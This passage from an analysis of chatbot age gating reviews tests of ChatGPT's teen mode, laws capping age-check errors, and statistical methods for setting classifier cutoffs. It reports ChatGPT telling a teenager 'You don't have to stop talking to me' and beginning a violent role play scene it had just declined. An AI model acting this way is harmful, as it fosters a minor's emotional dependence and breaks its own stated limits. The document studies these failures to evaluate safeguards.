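| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
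| Gave any resource (a hotline, a professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teen to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The averages don't show how much the results differed by topic. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts, none of which the experts thought needed them. Teenagers who get needless referrals could learn to ignore important ones.

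To test parental alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's. Testers then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, for under five minutes on some accounts and up to an hour on others, but no parent got an alert. In the longer mental-health tests, which ran for weeks, parents got four alerts. The two sent before the launch came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, while the two sent after it came within an hour of testing on those topics.

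OpenAI disputes the result. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The article also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. Alerts can't work until about three hours after an account is linked. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The test is therefore decent evidence that alerts can fail on properly linked accounts, but a poor measure of how often they do.

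Restricted mode did better at refusing harmful requests. ChatGPT generally did not provide self-harm methods or eating-restriction plans, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, both before and after the launch. It was less consistent with violent role play. It once declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. The testers also ran 168 prompts on emotional dependence, covering friendship and similar subjects, and got mostly the same answers as before. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

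The institute compared teenagers' accounts before and after the launch, and those accounts already had some protections in July, so none of these figures measures the share of harm that restricted mode prevents. Measuring that share would require running the same prompts in full mode. The comparison does suggest that the August changes added little protection against the harms tested, although OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media similarly told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version did not act very differently from the old one.

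ChatGPT did worse in a smaller test. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, which ran the August 2025 study under another name, set up four accounts for 13-year-olds in four countries. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of 120 direct prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs got harmful answers. The group counted an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even with a warning or a crisis resource, which may explain part of the gap between its findings and Common Sense Media's.

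The 41% figure is also not enough for the benefit formula, which depends on how often the same prompts get harmful answers in full mode. If that rate were 60%, restricted mode would prevent about 32% of the harmful answers. If it were 45%, restricted mode would prevent only 9%. OpenAI could run this comparison with little effort, and it would be more useful for setting a cutoff than another test of teen accounts alone.

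### Why the ratio differs by behavior

Restricted mode is a bundle of changes, and a missed minor does not face the same risk from each. The figures below are invented, with all costs in the same units:

| Behavior | Harm in full mode | Share prevented | Useful access lost | Benefit of flagging | Cost to a restricted adult | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic role play | 25 | 90% | 0.5 | 22 | 1 | 22 |
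| Diet advice | 20 | 70% | 2 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Violent fiction | 5 | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Erotic role play has a high ratio because minors lose little of value without it and a model can refuse it fairly reliably. Diet advice can be dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder, but a teenage athlete or an adult with diabetes may need it. Violent fiction includes much ordinary storytelling, so blocking it limits young writers and probably prevents less harm.

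Of the five cutoffs tabulated earlier for the running example, the best would be 0.5 for erotic role play, 1.0 for diet advice and 2.0 for violent fiction. Using 1.0 for all three would open erotic role play to 9,200 more minors and close violent fiction to 122,300 more adults. A single cutoff is right for several behaviors only if their ratios are close together.

The ratios also depend on the product. ChatGPT still limits erotic content for adults because OpenAI put its adult mode on hold, so flagging a minor prevents less harm of this kind than it would if that mode had launched. Some of the harm from diet advice falls on adults with eating disorders, whom an age gate doesn't protect. A safeguard that responds to signs of an eating disorder at any age might help more people and restrict fewer.

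Separate cutoffs are harder to explain to users, and an adult may not understand why the model will write a murder scene but not a love scene. A few levels of restriction could be a reasonable compromise. According to Fried (2026) in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI already has something close to this. Age prediction can take up to two weeks, and in the meantime users get added content protections that are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

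### Where a cost ratio can come from

One way to get a ratio is to ask people who understand the harm each error does. A panel could include child psychiatrists, parents, teenagers and adults who use the behavior. The question should be concrete, such as "How many adults would you restrict for a month to keep one 15-year-old out of erotic role play for that month?" Members answer privately, see the spread of answers, discuss their reasons and answer again. The operator should record the range as well as the median, since answers from 5 to 50 mean that the panel does not agree on a single cutoff.

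Psychiatrists may be good judges of harm to minors, but they have no special authority on what an adult's privacy is worth. It can therefore help to have experts estimate the harm to minors and the share of it that restrictions would prevent, and to have a wider group weigh that against the harm to adults.

Companies' public statements are another source, though usually a vague one. Altman called asking adults for identity documents a "privacy compromise" but a "worthy tradeoff", and did not say how many adults he would ask in order to find one minor. OpenAI also ranks safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, but readers can't work out from a ranking how many restricted adults would be acceptable for each missed minor avoided. If avoiding missed minors had absolute priority over adults' access, ChatGPT would have to restrict everyone who had not proved their age, and OpenAI does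 not do that.

An operator can also work backwards from a cutoff already in use to the tradeoff it implies. At a cutoff of 1.0 in the running example, the minors' and adults' curves are equally high, and there are nine adults for every minor. A slightly lower cutoff would therefore restrict nine more adults for each additional minor caught. An operator who is content with 1.0 acts as if one missed minor were as bad as nine restricted adults. The relevant number is the extra adults restricted per extra minor caught, not total restricted adults divided by total missed minors. At a cutoff of 0.5, that number is about 24, whereas dividing the totals gives 41.

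The implied ratio depends on how well the classifier separates minors from adults, as well as on its miss rate. With ChatGPT's reported miss rate of 12% and an assumed seven adults for every minor, the ratio would be about 10 if ChatGPT's classifier were like the one in the running example, but below 3 if it were like the improved version, where the minors' mean score is 3. An implied ratio may also reflect a legal deadline or a careless default rather than anyone's considered judgment. It is best used as a check, because an operator who sees the number may not want to defend it.

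### The dispute over values

Altman wrote that OpenAI puts safety first for teenagers, while adults should have as much freedom as possible without harming others. He acknowledged that these principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with the result. OpenAI's position is easiest to defend if restricted mode protects teenagers well and wrongly restricted adults can leave it quickly. Common Sense Media's results cast doubt on how well it protects teenagers, and the breaches at Discord and IDScan make leaving it less attractive to adults.

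Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) argues that teen mode may give parents false confidence and often does not switch on. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about middle school and eventually writing that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to teen mode. Fried reports that OpenAI replied that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take longer than the week the testers allowed.

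In terms of the benefit formula, a ban would prevent nearly all the harm ChatGPT does to the minors who are kept out, but it would also end their useful access. They might also turn to a more harmful chatbot. Common Sense Media (2026) found that xAI's Grok was poor at identifying minors and frequently produced sexual and violent material. The group does not want a permanent ban. Before testing the new mode, the Youth AI Safety Institute wrote that separate, age-appropriate experiences for minors were the right direction.

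The proposed ban on minors could affect adults too, because Common Sense Media also recommends treating anyone not verified as an adult as underage. Together, the two proposals would require every adult to prove their age or lose access to ChatGPT.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes age checks for all users. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would mark a device as a child's, and the device would signal this to apps and websites, so chatbots would not have to collect more personal information. This would restrict very few adults, but it would miss every minor whose parents did not set the flag. The Youth AI Safety Institute is skeptical of measures that depend on parents, because many parents do not understand or use the controls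 they already have.

The choice between a child flag and a classifier depends partly on how many adults the operator would accept restricting to catch one more minor. In the running example, if parents set the flag for 40% of minors, it would miss 60,000 minors and restrict almost no adults. The classifier misses 15,900 minors and restricts 142,800 adults, or about 3.2 adults for each additional minor it catches. The flag is better only if the operator would accept restricting fewer adults than that per minor. An operator could also use both.

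Civil-liberties writers object to age checks more generally. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt after the IDScan breach, argued that no form of age verification is safe. Behavioral estimates avoid collecting documents, but Molly Buckley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects to them too. In a June 2026 essay on Techdirt's *age estimation* page, she argued that they would entrench the data collection behind targeted advertising and that errors would block some people from lawful speech. Buckley was writing about laws that restrict social media. A chatbot that still answers most questions in restricted mode takes away less than a ban does, but her point about errors applies to both.

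Some versions of this objection reject the cost ratio itself. If access to lawful information is a right, then catching one more minor does not justify wrongly denying it to nine adults, because each adult is wronged individually, and adding up their small losses misses that. A supporter of the cost ratio can answer that minors have a claim to protection too, and that any choice of cutoff, including having none, determines how many minors go without it. Much then depends on whether a restriction that an adult can lift in two minutes denies a right or only burdens it, as showing identification in a bar does.

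An operator who takes the rights view seriously could limit the share of adults it restricts before considering any benefit to minors. In the running example, a 5% limit would mean a cutoff of about 1.64 and 36,100 missed minors. Limiting missed minors to 5% instead would mean restricting 36% of adults. Neither this classifier nor the improved version can meet both limits at any cutoff.

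## Error limits in laws and standards

At least two sets of US rules now limit the share of minors an age gate may miss, but neither limits the share of adults it may restrict. One is from New York and applies to social media platforms, and the other applies only to Meta. California's new chatbot law sets no limit on error rates. It lets operators either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

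### Caps on missed minors

New York sets its limits in the rules for its SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalized feeds and nighttime notifications for minors who don't have a parent's consent. The state's attorney general released the final rules in July 2026, and they take effect on January 25, 2027. According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary, *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), the rules cover platforms where users spend at least 20% of their time on personalized feeds of other users' posts. They don't cover a chatbot that has no such feed.

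Meta agreed to its error limits in a settlement with 52 attorneys general over Facebook and Instagram. A federal judge entered the judgment on August 26, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. The table combines the settlement terms published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2026), with the New York figures in Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. Each number is the highest share of minors that a method may misclassify as adults.

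| Age | New York | Meta, methods licensed from others | Meta, its own methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% | 3% | 7%, then 5% after two years |
| 14–15 | 2% | 3% | 7%, then 5% after two years |
| 16 | 8% | 10% | 14%, then 10% after two years |
| 17 | 15% | 10% | 14%, then 10% after two years |

New York also has a 1% limit for ages 8 to 12 and a 0.1% limit for younger children. Both documents, like NIST, call these "false positive" rates.

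Meta's limits apply to ages 13 to 15 as one group and ages 16 to 17 as another. A method that passed 5% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds would meet the 10% limit for the older group if the two ages were equally common. The settlement therefore isn't necessarily stricter than New York on 17-year-olds.

The limits loosen with age because a 17-year-old is hard to tell from an 18-year-old. In comments on a California proposal, EFF (2025) cited NIST tests in which error rates for 17-year-olds exceeded 40%. A higher challenge age can bring the rate for face estimation below 15%, but more young adults then fail the check. An executive at Verifymy, which sells age checks based on email addresses, told Biometric Update that New York's limits for 16- and 17-year-olds were "pragmatic" because adults should face little friction too.

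### What a compliant miss rate can hide

New York leaves refusals and inconclusive results out of its limits. Suppose a platform offers only a selfie check, and 1,000 17-year-olds try it. The check gives no clear answer for 400 of them and passes 90 of the other 600, or 15%, which meets the limit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, says in its commentary *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* that a platform may presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor. In that case, 490 of the 1,000 would get the personalized feed. The attorney general could notice this because the annual certification report must record inconclusive results, but the public might not because the reports don't have to be published.

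The limits also apply to each method separately. Suppose two methods each pass 15% of 17-year-olds and their mistakes are unrelated. If users rejected by one method can try the other, about 28% of 17-year-olds will get through. *Age Assurance Rules* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the same institute, therefore recommends accuracy limits for the whole system as well as for each method.

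Deliberate deception is harder to quantify. Meta's limits exclude it, though the settlement requires Meta to monitor for likely cases. New York requires methods to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that such a figure depends on which tricks the testers try. If testers made 900 crude attempts and 100 sophisticated ones, a method could score 98% by catching all the crude attempts and only 80 of the sophisticated ones.

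### The missing cap on restricted adults

An operator could meet any cap on missed minors without a classifier by restricting every user. In the running example, that would restrict all 900,000 adults. Meeting a 10% cap with the classifier would require a cutoff of about 0.72, which would restrict about 213,000 adults.

Operators usually have commercial reasons not to treat every adult as a minor. Adults whom Meta wrongly places in teen accounts will by default be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and they will be locked out of everything except messaging from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta would lose a lot of advertising revenue if it did this to every adult. It is more likely that an operator will pick a cheap method with a high false-alarm rate because that is enough to comply. The Knight-Georgetown Institute makes this criticism of New York's rules, which require certifiers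 to measure the share of adults wrongly turned away but set no maximum.

New York and the Meta settlement instead give wrongly restricted adults an appeal. The settlement requires Meta to decide appeals in "a timely manner" and explain its decisions. Appeals don't limit how many adults are wrongly restricted, but they help those who notice the error and are willing to prove their age. They also make false alarms somewhat more expensive for the operator, which has to process the appeals.

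Winecoff and Cooper would set limits and penalties for both errors. A regulator that did this would have to check that some available classifier could meet both limits at once. In the running example, a gate could satisfy limits of 10% for missed minors and 25% for restricted adults, but not 10% for both. The improved classifier, with the minors' mean score at 3, could miss 10% of minors while restricting only about 4% of adults. Operators can meet a single limit just by moving the cutoff, but a pair of limits gives them a reason to buy a better classifier or add a second check.

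### Duties to use a reasonable method

Most of the other rules regulate how the operator checks age but do not limit the error rate. California's 2024 law on addictive social media, SB 976, requires platforms to "reasonably determine" that a user is not a minor before showing a personalized feed. Under the proposed regulations, described in the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, a method would have to be "reasonably effective" at identifying people under 18, perform consistently and produce a measurable accuracy rate. Platforms would also have to publish a report on their methods, but the department set no minimum accuracy.

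In the United Kingdom, services that allow pornography or certain other harmful material must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. Guidance from Ofcom, the regulator, lists four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Technical accuracy concerns performance under test conditions, and robustness concerns performance in real use. Ofcom set no minimum for either. New York's proposed rules do include minimum performance levels, which Biometric Update's *New York’s proposed age assurance rules ‘clearest and smartest’ to emerge* called the piece missing from UK legislation. Ofcom is now refining its definition.

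Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. The platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep them off, but the law doesn't specify what error rate is reasonable. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, platforms should consider whether an age check is accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory. The guidelines don't set a maximum error rate either.

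Regulators also refer to two technical standards, ISO/IEC 27566 and IEEE 2089.1, but give them different weight. California's proposal would let a platform use a method that meets the ISO standard as a possible basis for a reasonable determination. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, which certifies age checks, New York's proposal would have required a method to meet one of these standards or an equivalent, as well as the state's own accuracy limits. Certification to a standard alone would therefore not have shown that a vendor's miss rate was low enough for New York.

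A duty of this kind doesn't clearly favor either error. The operator sets the cutoff and has to defend it later, so it will tend to accept whichever error harms it less. Often that will be treating minors as adults, since wrongly restricted adults complain and cancel subscriptions, while a minor in full mode is easy to overlook. After a lawsuit or a well-publicized death, the same operator might decide that restricting more adults is safer.

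### Age signals from the device

California's Digital Age Assurance Act moves part of the age check from the app to the device. Smalley reports in *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* that parents setting up a phone, laptop or tablet will be asked for their children's ages, and the device will send apps the user's age bracket, which is one of four. The law doesn't require photo ID. Companies can be fined up to $7,500 per affected child for breaking the law, but they aren't liable for mistakes if they make an effort to follow it.

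An app that receives this signal is treated as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, but it must not willfully disregard "clear and convincing" information of its own that the user's age is different. For users who arrive without a signal, the classifier may still be the main evidence. For users with an adult signal, such as a 15-year-old on a parent's old phone, the classifier has to find evidence strong enough to override the signal.

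The second job can require a much higher cutoff. Suppose that devices correctly identify 70,000 of the 100,000 minors in the running example and report the other 30,000, along with all 900,000 adults, as adults. The base rate among users with an adult signal is then 3.2%. US courts treat "clear and convincing" as a more demanding standard than "more likely than not" but give it no percentage. If the operator reads it as a 75% probability, the cutoff has to be about 3.25:

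| Cutoff | Minors caught, of 30,000 | Adults restricted, of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25,200 | 142,800 |
| 3.25 | 3,200 | 500 |

At the higher cutoff, the gate restricts hardly any adults but misses nearly nine in ten of the minors whom the devices misidentified. The legal standard describes when an operator must stop relying on the signal, but an operator more concerned about missed minors could offer a second check at a lower probability.

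Some evidence in a conversation, such as a user's statement that they are 13, is much stronger than a behavioral score. ChatGPT failed to act on statements like this in Common Sense Media's test. A regulator could plausibly argue that such a statement is clear and convincing information, though a court might want more than one sentence that could be a joke or part of a story.

### Why a knowledge standard discourages looking

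If an operator has duties only towards users it knows are minors, it takes on a new duty, and possibly a new liability, each time its classifier identifies one. An operator with no classifier knows of fewer minors and so has fewer duties. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that a company chose not to find out.

California has been moving away from this approach. Until the end of 2026, SB 976 restricts personalized feeds only for users the platform knows are minors. From January 1, 2027, it restricts them for everyone except users whom the platform knows or reasonably determines to be adults, unless a parent consents. A platform that doesn't check users' ages will then be unable to show those feeds to adults. The state's companion-chatbot law had a similar weakness, because some of its duties applied only when the operator knew a user was a minor. SB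 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, deletes those provisions.

Operators still have some incentive not to check users' ages themselves. The device signal counts as knowledge, and an operator has to depart from it only when it has strong information of its own. An operator that analyzes its users' conversations for signs of age is more likely to have such information than one that doesn't.

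### California's choice for chatbots

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives operators two options.

The operator must first try to determine the user's age through the Digital Age Assurance Act. If that isn't possible, it must use the age determination required by SB 976, which depends on regulations written for social media. According to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), the department is still reviewing public comments on those regulations and must adopt them by January 1, 2027.

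The second option is to give every user the protections meant for children. By default, the chatbot would not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. Users could chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. An operator could change these settings only with actual knowledge that the user was not a child, and a device signal would probably count. The other protections would stay on for everyone, including measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, flattering users excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

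The second option may suit a homework helper, whose adult users would lose little they want, but it would ruin a romantic companion app. Operators whose adult customers want what children can't have will therefore mostly choose to determine ages. The minors these operators fail to identify are also the ones who face the most risk.

Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a child harmed by certain violations can sue. If a court treated all 15,900 missed minors in the running example as negligent violations, the operator could owe $79.5 million. There is no penalty for restricting an adult, so the operator would owe no fines for the 142,800 adults it restricted. But missing a minor is probably not a violation if the operator followed the prescribed steps. If so, the penalties give operators a stronger reason to follow the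 procedure than to catch the minors it misses.

Audits may not change this much. From 2029, larger operators need an independent child safety audit every two years, though those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor must report on policies, mitigations and internal controls, but doesn't have to report a miss rate.

### Which error each rule favors

| Rule | Example | What the operator has to show | Error it favors |
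|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on missed minors | New York; Meta settlement | A miss rate under the limit | Restricted adults |
| Duty of process | SB 976 proposal; UK guidance | A reasonable, tested method | Whichever costs the operator less |
| Protection by default | SB 1119, second option | Child protections for all users | Restricted adults |
| Duty based on knowledge | California's earlier chatbot provisions | Action on the ages it knows | Missed minors |

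A cap and a default both favor restricting adults, but they can lead to very different amounts of age checking. Meta's settlement requires it to assess every user in the participating states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, argued for a default in its comments on New York's proposal. It wanted platforms to switch off personalized feeds and nighttime notifications for everyone, and to determine a user's age only when that user asked to turn them on (EPIC, 2025).

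If three in ten adults in the running example asked, the service would check 270,000 adults, plus any minors who asked. That is far fewer than a million, but more than the 142,800 adults whom the classifier would wrongly flag at a cutoff of 1.0. Adults who never asked would give no extra information about themselves, whereas the classifier has to analyze everyone.

EPIC also suggested that platforms use data they already hold to identify adults. That would bring back a classifier, but users would start in restricted mode and stay there unless the classifier identified them as adults with enough confidence.

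## Calculating the cutoff

Where the law leaves the choice open, an operator can calculate the cutoff from its cost ratio, its base rate and the distribution of scores among minors and adults. The calculation is short, and it goes wrong mostly when the probabilities or cost ratios are less reliable than they look.

### From a cost ratio to a probability

Suppose a user has a probability p of being a minor. If the operator leaves that user in full mode, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed minor. If it restricts them, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a restricted adult. It should therefore restrict the user when

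p × (cost of a missed minor) > (1 − p) × (cost of a restricted adult)

Dividing both sides by the cost of a restricted adult leaves only the cost ratio, r. The condition becomes p × r > 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + r)

If missing one minor is as bad as restricting nine adults, the probability cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is as bad as restricting four adults, the cutoff is 20%, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

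The formula adds 1 to r, which is easy to forget. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's cutoff is 10%, but r is 9, because one of the ten biopsies finds the cancer and the other nine are unnecessary.

At a cutoff of 10%, the gate restricts some people who are very probably adults. This is the intended result, because treating a minor as an adult does more harm than restricting an adult. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment even if it is most likely legitimate.

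Elkan also warns against measuring the costs of different outcomes from different baselines, a mistake that appears in the cost table of a published dataset on German loan applicants and that an operator could easily repeat. In the earlier example with a ratio of 20, a missed minor cost 30 units and a flagged minor cost 10, made up of 6 units of remaining harm and 4 of lost access. An operator who also subtracts the 4 units of useful access from the cost of a missed minor counts them twice, which lowers the ratio to 16 and raises the cutoff from 4.8% to 5.9%.

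### From a probability to a score

To apply a probability cutoff to raw scores, the operator has to find the score at which users have that probability. In the running example, the minors' curve at score s is e^(2s − 2) times as high as the adults' curve. Multiplying this by the starting odds, π / (1 − π), gives the odds that a user with that score is a minor. Those odds equal 1 / r at

score cutoff = 1 + ½ × ln[(1 − π) / (π × r)]

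With a base rate of 10% and a ratio of 9, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cutoff is 1.0. If restricting one adult counts as one unit of harm and missing one minor counts as nine, the total harm at this cutoff is about 285,600 units. Restricting everyone would cause 900,000 units of harm, as would restricting no one, since that would miss 100,000 minors.

| Cost ratio | Base rate | Probability cutoff | Score cutoff | Minors caught | Adults restricted |
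|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 84% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 2% | 10% | 1.85 | 56% | 3.2% |

An operator can get the same answers from the ROC curve. Its slope is the rise in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate when the cutoff drops a little. The extra minors caught are proportional to π, and the extra adults restricted are proportional to 1 − π. Lowering the cutoff stops being worthwhile when the extra adults outnumber the extra minors by r to 1, which happens where

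slope = (1 − π) / (π × r)

The slopes for the three rows of the table are 1, 9 and 5.4. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses the same rule to choose cutoffs for a test of liver scarring, but replaces the two error costs with the benefit and harm of treatment.

Some common methods for picking a point on the curve don't take costs as an input, but they still imply a cost ratio. Youden's index, which is popular in medicine, chooses the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the running example, that cutoff is 1.0 at any base rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this method implies a cost ratio of (1 − π) / π, where π is the share of users who are minors. The ratio is 9 when 10% of users are minors and 49 when 2% are. It is hard to see why missing a minor should be about five times as bad on a service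 that has fewer of them.

Tuning for overall accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which sets the ratio at 1. The most accurate cutoff in the example is 2.10, which classifies 93% of accounts correctly and misses 53,900 minors. For an operator whose ratio is 9, the weighted errors at that cutoff total about 501,500 units, 76% more than at a cutoff of 1.0. Accuracy is still a very common measure. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. The free software library scikit-learn includes a tool that tunes a cutoff to stated error weights instead, so convenience is a weak reason to tune for accuracy.

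### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula 1 / (1 + r) contains no base rate, so a 10% cutoff can suit any service, but only if the probabilities are right for that service's users.

Suppose an office service where 2% of accounts belong to minors adopts, unchanged, a classifier that learned its probabilities on the running example's service, where 10% do. The classifier still assigns a 10% probability to a user with a score of 1.0. But the curves for minors and adults are equally high at that score, so the score is no evidence either way, and the correct probability on the office service is 2%. With the uncorrected probabilities, the gate restricts 155,500 adults and misses 3,200 minors. At a ratio of 9, the weighted errors total 184,000 units, slightly more than the 180,000 with no gate. Once the operator corrects the probabilities, the same 10% cutoff falls at a score of 1.85 and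 the total drops to 110,800.

Elkan proved a formula for the correction when only the base rate has changed. The operator multiplies each user's odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Here that is 1/49 divided by 1/9, or about 0.18, which turns a reported probability of 38% into 10%.

This shifts every user's log-odds by the same constant. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead estimates the constant from a pilot sample with known outcomes, choosing the shift that makes the average probability equal the observed share of cases. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that cutoffs tuned on development data did not carry over to settings with a different base rate, while a cost-based rule applied to recalibrated scores did.

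A pilot sample is safer than the formula because the base rate is rarely the only thing that changes. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts blocked coronary arteries. The condition was present in 31% of the patients used to develop the model and 44% of those in Innsbruck, where other researchers tested it. Elkan's formula would have raised every probability for Innsbruck, but the model's predictions there were already too high. The formula could mislead a chatbot operator in the same way, for instance if the minors who lie about their age also write more like adults.

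Calibration can matter more than small differences in how well classifiers rank people. Van Calster and colleagues compare two heart disease risk models that were tested on 2 million British patients and had almost identical areas under the ROC curve (0.771 and 0.776). At a 20% cutoff, one model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other selected 206 because it overestimated their risk.

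Training data can cause the same problem. Developers sometimes train a classifier on equal numbers of minors and adults, which teaches it a base rate of 50%. If nobody corrects for this, a 10% cutoff in the running example falls at a score of about −0.1 and restricts 54% of adults.

Doing better than restricting everyone or no one is a low bar for the gate. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a miscalibrated model can beat both defaults and still do much worse than it would after recalibration.

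If the scores rank users well but the probabilities are inaccurate, the operator can also search a labeled sample for the score cutoff whose errors do the least total harm, without using the probabilities. The operator must weight minors and adults in the sample to match their real proportions. If the sample contains 5,000 of each and 10% of users are minors, each adult has to count nine times as much as each minor.

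### Capping one error

An operator that can't decide how to weigh the two errors against each other can cap the rate of one and minimize the rate of the other. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It also doesn't require a base rate. The earlier cutoff of 0.72, which met a 10% cap on missed minors, is an example.

The cutoff doesn't change with the base rate because the cap depends only on the minors' curve. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with a user who wants to keep one type of error below 5%. When the other class became twice as common, the cutoff that minimized total errors moved to 0.65, where the rate of that error was 25.7%. The Neyman–Pearson cutoff stayed at 1.65 and kept the rate at 5%.

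The drawback is that a fixed cap implies a different cost ratio on each service. The 10% cap implies a ratio of about 16 on a service where a tenth of users are minors and about 86 on one where 2% are. The gate restricts 24% of adults on both services, although the second has a far smaller share of minors.

#### Meeting the cap with confidence

The operator has to estimate the miss rate from a sample, and a cutoff that just meets the cap on the sample has roughly an even chance of failing to meet it among all users. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases from the same two bell curves as the running example and chose the cutoff that just met a 5% cap in each. About half of the classifiers met the cap in the population. Cross-validation, which averages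 the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

Their remedy is to hold back some known cases of the protected class from training and leave a safety margin when setting the cutoff on them. For an age gate, these are minors of known age. Write n for the number of minors in the sample, α for the cap and δ for the chance of breaking it that the operator will accept. The cutoff may miss at most m of the sampled minors, where m is the largest number for which

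P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m) ≤ δ

If a gate's true miss rate for minors were α, the probability of it missing so few in the sample would be at most δ. The table uses a 10% cap and δ = 5%. The last column shows roughly how many adults the gate would restrict in the running example.

| Minors in the sample | Misses allowed | Share of the sample | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0% | 391,000 |
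| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 327,000 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% | 239,000 |
| 10,000 | 950 | 9.5% | 221,000 |

A cutoff chosen this way needs at least 29 known minors to give 95% confidence in a 10% cap, and at least 59 for a 5% cap. The table also shows that more adults are wrongly blocked when the sample is small. Increasing the sample from 100 known minors to 1,000 would spare about 88,000 adults, and may cost less than building a better classifier.

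The guarantee covers only minors like those in the sample. If the operator uses people who gave a teenager's age, the sample leaves out every minor who claimed to be an adult, and the miss rate for those minors could be well above the cap. A smaller problem is that a few adults may have given a teenager's age. Their low scores count as missed minors and push the cutoff lower than necessary. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts Tong and colleagues' method for wrong labels of this kind and makes it less overcautious.

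*Conformal risk control*, a newer method, gives a weaker guarantee. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), it keeps the expected error under the cap, and it suits false negative rates because they move in only one direction as a rule gets stricter. With 1,000 known minors and a 10% cap, it would allow 99 misses instead of 84. That restricts fewer adults, but the operator's particular gate would have about a 48% chance of exceeding the cap. A company that calibrates hundreds of gates might care mainly about the average error, but one that must certify a single gate to a regulator needs the stricter limit.

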